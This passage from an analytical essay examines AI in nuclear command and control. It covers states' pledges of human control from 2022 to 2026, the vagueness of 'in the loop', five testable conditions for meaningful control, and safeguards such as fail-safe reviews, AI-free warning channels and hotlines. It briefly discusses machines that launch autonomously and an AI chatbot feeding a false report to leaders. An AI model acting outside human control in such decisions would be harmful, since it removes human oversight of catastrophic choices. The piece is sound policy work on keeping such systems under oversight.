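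If a decapitating attack had caused the silence, the machine that launches would be the most certain to retaliate. A crew might hesitate, and officers using the reporting machine might find no successor. This certainty matters less the more often silence has other causes. In the emergencies of 1981, 1991 and 2001, a president was unconscious, cut off or hard to reach, but there was no nuclear attack.

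A country with submarines at sea can take hours to find out what has happened, so it has little reason to accept more automation than the reporting machine. A country whose weapons would not survive a first strike has more reason to, and Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker, declining states. Such a state would probably also have fewer sensors and communication links to help it tell a fault from an attack.

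## What human control of nuclear decisions requires

Seven of the nine nuclear states have publicly promised some form of human control over nuclear weapons. These promises seem to rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they cover different steps of the command chain, and some leave out the software that could warn a leader that an attack is under way.

### What governments have promised

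The most detailed promise comes from France, the United Kingdom and the United States, in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022). They wrote it for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges them to work towards disarmament. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" matters most for AI, because it covers the warnings and briefings leaders receive before a decision. They also promised procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis.

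In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House statement quoted by Renshaw and Hunnicutt in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. That wording does not cover the analysis before the decision or the transmission of the order after it.

In its defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes the provision, Section 1638.

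On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution sponsored by Mexico. It demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. It also urged nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems would not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

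The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear state voted in favour. According to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia thought the nuclear states should discuss the subject among themselves first. France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the text did not reflect AI's possible benefits for command systems, and China gave similar reasons.

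The Western powers had already promised much of what the resolution asked for, so their votes suggest an objection to UN involvement more than a wish to automate launches. Consistent with this, Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the US also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, although it had supported a similar one a year earlier, and warned of a "global governance regime".

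Russia and China have described their positions in looser terms. In December 2024 Russia told the UN that human control was an important constraint on weapons that use AI. But it opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, because they have no clear legal definition. A Chinese white paper of November 2025 called for people to take "ultimate responsibility" and for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control. India and Pakistan have also endorsed human control of nuclear decisions. The Arms Control Association lists no such promise from Israel or North Korea.

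### What states agreed and refused in 2026

Russia seemed to move closer to the others in spring 2026. Its report to that year's NPT review conference described human involvement and judgement as decisive in the field of nuclear weapons and noted that the president decides whether to use them. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a Strategic Simplicity newsletter article written before the conference, reported no known earlier Russian statement like it and expressed hope that it might open the way to an agreed text.

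*The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) reports that a wide range of countries supported language on human control of nuclear command systems, but Russia called it unnecessary and the drafters took it out. The NPT conference then ended without agreement on any final document. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because InDepthNews reports that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts.

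The United States told the same conference that it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. As worded, this is slightly stronger than the 2022 promise, which covered only "critical" actions.

When Donald Trump and Xi met at the White House that September, Xi urged that AI stay under human control while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

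*Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that advanced AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The quotation does not mention nuclear weapons, but a nuclear launch would plainly be a major military action. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

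The table shows which steps of the chain each commitment covers.

| Commitment | Information that reaches the leader | The decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Covered if "critical" | Covered | Covered if "critical" |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Not covered | Assumes that the president decides | Covered |
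| UN resolution, 2025 (not binding) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Unclear | Covered | Unclear |

### What "in the loop" leaves open

The Pentagon's 2012 definitions concerned weapons that pick targets. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon needs an operator to select specific targets and authorise attacks on them. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon can act alone but the operator can stop it. These definitions suit a drone with one operator better than a nuclear chain, in which many people handle a warning before a president decides.

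The wording of a commitment can determine whether a particular system is allowed. A government could argue that Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode complies with the Biden–Xi statement because a human made the decision months earlier. The mode would be much harder to reconcile with the US defence act, which requires human action when the order is carried out. Perimeter, as most accounts describe it, would satisfy both because a crew sends the launch order.

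None of these wordings specifies how much the human must know. A president who spends 30 seconds on an AI summary and then approves the first option is in the loop, and so is an officer who forwards an AI assessment without reading it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published in September 2026, asks what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they have to rely on them.

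Other critics agree that approval alone changes little. An article in War on the Rocks argues that avoiding a "Skynet" scenario, in which AI takes over nuclear weapons, does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or a way to hold one another to account. In September 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) reported that no talks were under way on putting the principle into practice. The association's article *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), in *Arms Control Today*, argues that agreements between states must turn the principle into operational safeguards.

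The critics are right that requiring human approval does not by itself catch errors that enter before the decision. In November 1979 a launch would have needed a human decision, but the direct sensor feeds, not that requirement, exposed the false attack. Human approval does still prevent a launch in which nobody has had the chance to doubt the warning.

### Five conditions for control

Under a stricter definition, a nuclear decision would be under human control only if five conditions held. An exercise or inspection could check each condition, which partly answers Russia's complaint that the usual phrases are too vague. The table applies the conditions to a president who has five minutes and one AI-written summary, and to a Cabinet secretary who has just become acting president and has never been briefed.

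| Condition | How to check it | President with one AI summary | Unbriefed successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to ask a question and hear the answer | Time it in an unannounced exercise | Barely met | Probably not met |
| Evidence that no AI has processed | Switch off the AI and see what is left | Not met | Not met, unless an officer reads out the sensor reports |
| Knowledge of the tool's limits | Plant a typical error and see if anyone catches it | Depends on training | Not met |
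| Authority to refuse or wait | See whether waiting is on the list of options | Met in law | Met in law, but the successor may not know it |
| Lawful right to decide | Have officers identify the successor from incomplete reports of deaths | Met | In doubt |

The president in the first case has the legal authority to decide and is free to refuse. Reading the summary might take a minute and authenticating an order another, which leaves three minutes to question a sensor site and get a reply. But every fact in front of the president has come through one program. If that program has reported a doubtful satellite detection as a definite attack, the president has no other source to check it against, and so no reason to refuse.

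An officer could put two lines above the summary, taken directly from the sensors: "Satellites: about 200 launches. Radars: nothing yet, and nothing expected for six minutes." The president could read them in a few seconds and would know what to ask. They would also help the president catch a mistake in a summary that an officer wrote without AI.

The successor is in a worse position, with about four minutes left after the search and little idea of when to distrust the AI's explanation. Much of this problem has to be addressed beforehand, by giving everyone in the line of succession a few hours of training. During a crisis, an officer on the call could be assigned to explain what the AI gets wrong and to tell the successor that waiting is allowed.

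No president would have had enough time to decide after a submarine attack on Washington, with or without AI, so by this definition human control was already weak before AI arrived. A defender of present arrangements could object that this makes the definition too strict, but it still provides a test for a new tool, which is whether the tool makes any of the five conditions easier or harder to meet. A tool that saves two minutes but removes the only independent evidence would fail that test.

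### Safeguards and their costs

Several proposals would strengthen one or more of these conditions. The broadest is the fail-safe review, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) describes as a comprehensive, independent and periodic check that nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. NTI wants every nuclear state to carry out such reviews with AI in mind, because AI may undermine assumptions behind earlier reviews, for example that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately.

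A review is best at finding hidden connections. In 1980 it might have caught the design flaw that let a routine line-check message look like a real attack warning. Today reviewers could look for one model that serves two sensors, or for an intelligence chatbot whose reports reach the emergency conference. They would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, and they would need to understand both AI and nuclear operations, which few people do. Software can also change between reviews, so each major update would require a new review.

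Risk assessment would come before the military puts a tool into use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* proposes measuring how often a model produces fabricated information under realistic conditions. Testers would also watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and would attack the system to see how the software and its users respond. These tests could reveal that a summary leaves out the words "not confirmed", or that a crew stops checking the tool's answers after a week of correct ones.

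The memo would have the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command carry out the assessments. Strategic Command knows the work best, but it also wants the tools, so an outside team with the power to delay a tool would be more credible. A delay, however, could leave officers with worse equipment for longer. Good results would still leave some doubt. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, argues in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no model or simulation can capture the whole command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises crucial but insufficient.

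A government could also bar AI from certain jobs. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) calls for physically disconnecting warning algorithms from launch systems and banning AI from choosing nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war. He also proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block any step towards nuclear use until a human approved it. Disconnection would prevent a false warning from causing a launch without human involvement. Banning AI from choosing targets would keep strikes devised by software off the president's list of options.

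Disconnecting the two systems has few drawbacks, because people already carry the decision from one to the other. The targeting ban has greater drawbacks, because a president who wanted a small, unplanned strike might have to wait longer for it or choose a larger one already planned. A firebreak brings back the always/never problem, since it could fail and block a lawful order. States would also struggle to confirm that a rival had kept such rules, which is why Kimball wants regular reports and independent audits. But following the rules protects a government from its own software even if its rivals don't follow them.

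Bans on AI in nuclear command would not cover ordinary intelligence tools, like the chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship. Keeping one warning channel free of AI gives some protection whatever the source of the error. In the earlier example, one model handled two sensors and half of its errors on one recurred on the other, so a confirmed alarm was only 16% likely to be real. Suppose officers then check a separate sensor without AI, recognise 99% of real attacks, and wrongly confirm one false alarm in 100. Their confirmation would raise the probability of a real attack to about 95%, or to only about 66% if they wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten.

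The gain would be smaller if the officers and the model had both relied on the same false intelligence report. The channel would also have to avoid shared computers of any kind, because the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 happened without AI. It would need extra staff, who would have to keep practising a skill that the AI had made mostly unnecessary. If they failed to recognise a new type of missile, their disagreement with the model might delay a justified response, so the president should see both the officers' report and the model's, and neither should be able to cancel the other.

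Crisis hotlines help states correct mistaken beliefs about each other's intentions. The Congressional Research Service groups them with missile launch notifications as measures to reduce the risk of accidental war. A call could have explained the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 or India's accidental missile launch of 2022, but India did not use its hotline.

A bare denial over a hotline would not help much, because an attacker would lie. Suppose an alarm has a 50% chance of being real, an innocent country would always deny an attack, and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time. A denial would lower the chance of an attack only to about 49%. A hotline is more useful when the caller gives details that the other side can check on its own radar, such as a rocket's launch site and planned course. Such a call takes minutes, and a country's questions may reveal what its sensors can see. The AI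 safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed on would help with a missile warning only if the people who answered could reach duty officers at once.

Slower talks could reduce misunderstandings before a crisis. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) suggests that China or the United States could share its analysis of how dangerous a particular AI system is and let the other correct it. Some corrections might be false, but each side would at least learn what the other feared.

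### The risk of leaving AI out

Military leaders argue that refusing AI would also be dangerous. The head of Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to its mission because it helps staff interpret vast amounts of data. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, had argued that AI would improve deterrence but also wanted research into the cascading risks and unexpected behaviour it could bring to nuclear decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a paper from outside the armed forces, describes opportunities to use AI in planning, predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and nuclear surety, which covers the safety, security and control of the weapons.

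This argument is strongest where officers already have more data than they can handle. A tired analyst may miss a real launch or an intruder in the network, and an enemy may use AI to attack a system that people defend without it. Even the sceptics in War on the Rocks think AI could improve nuclear command systems if the military does not rush to add it. Promising uses such as maintenance and network defence also do not feed directly into the president's decision, so a government could adopt them without giving the president an AI summary.

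Better warning software does not automatically make the whole system safer. Suppose that officers without AI accept two of every 100 false alarms as real. An AI filter removes half of the false alarms, but officers trust the remaining 50 more and accept 5% of them. They would then accept an average of 2.5 false alarms instead of two. The filter reduces mistakes only if officers accept fewer than 4% of the remaining false alarms, and its developers cannot measure that rate without testing the officers as well.
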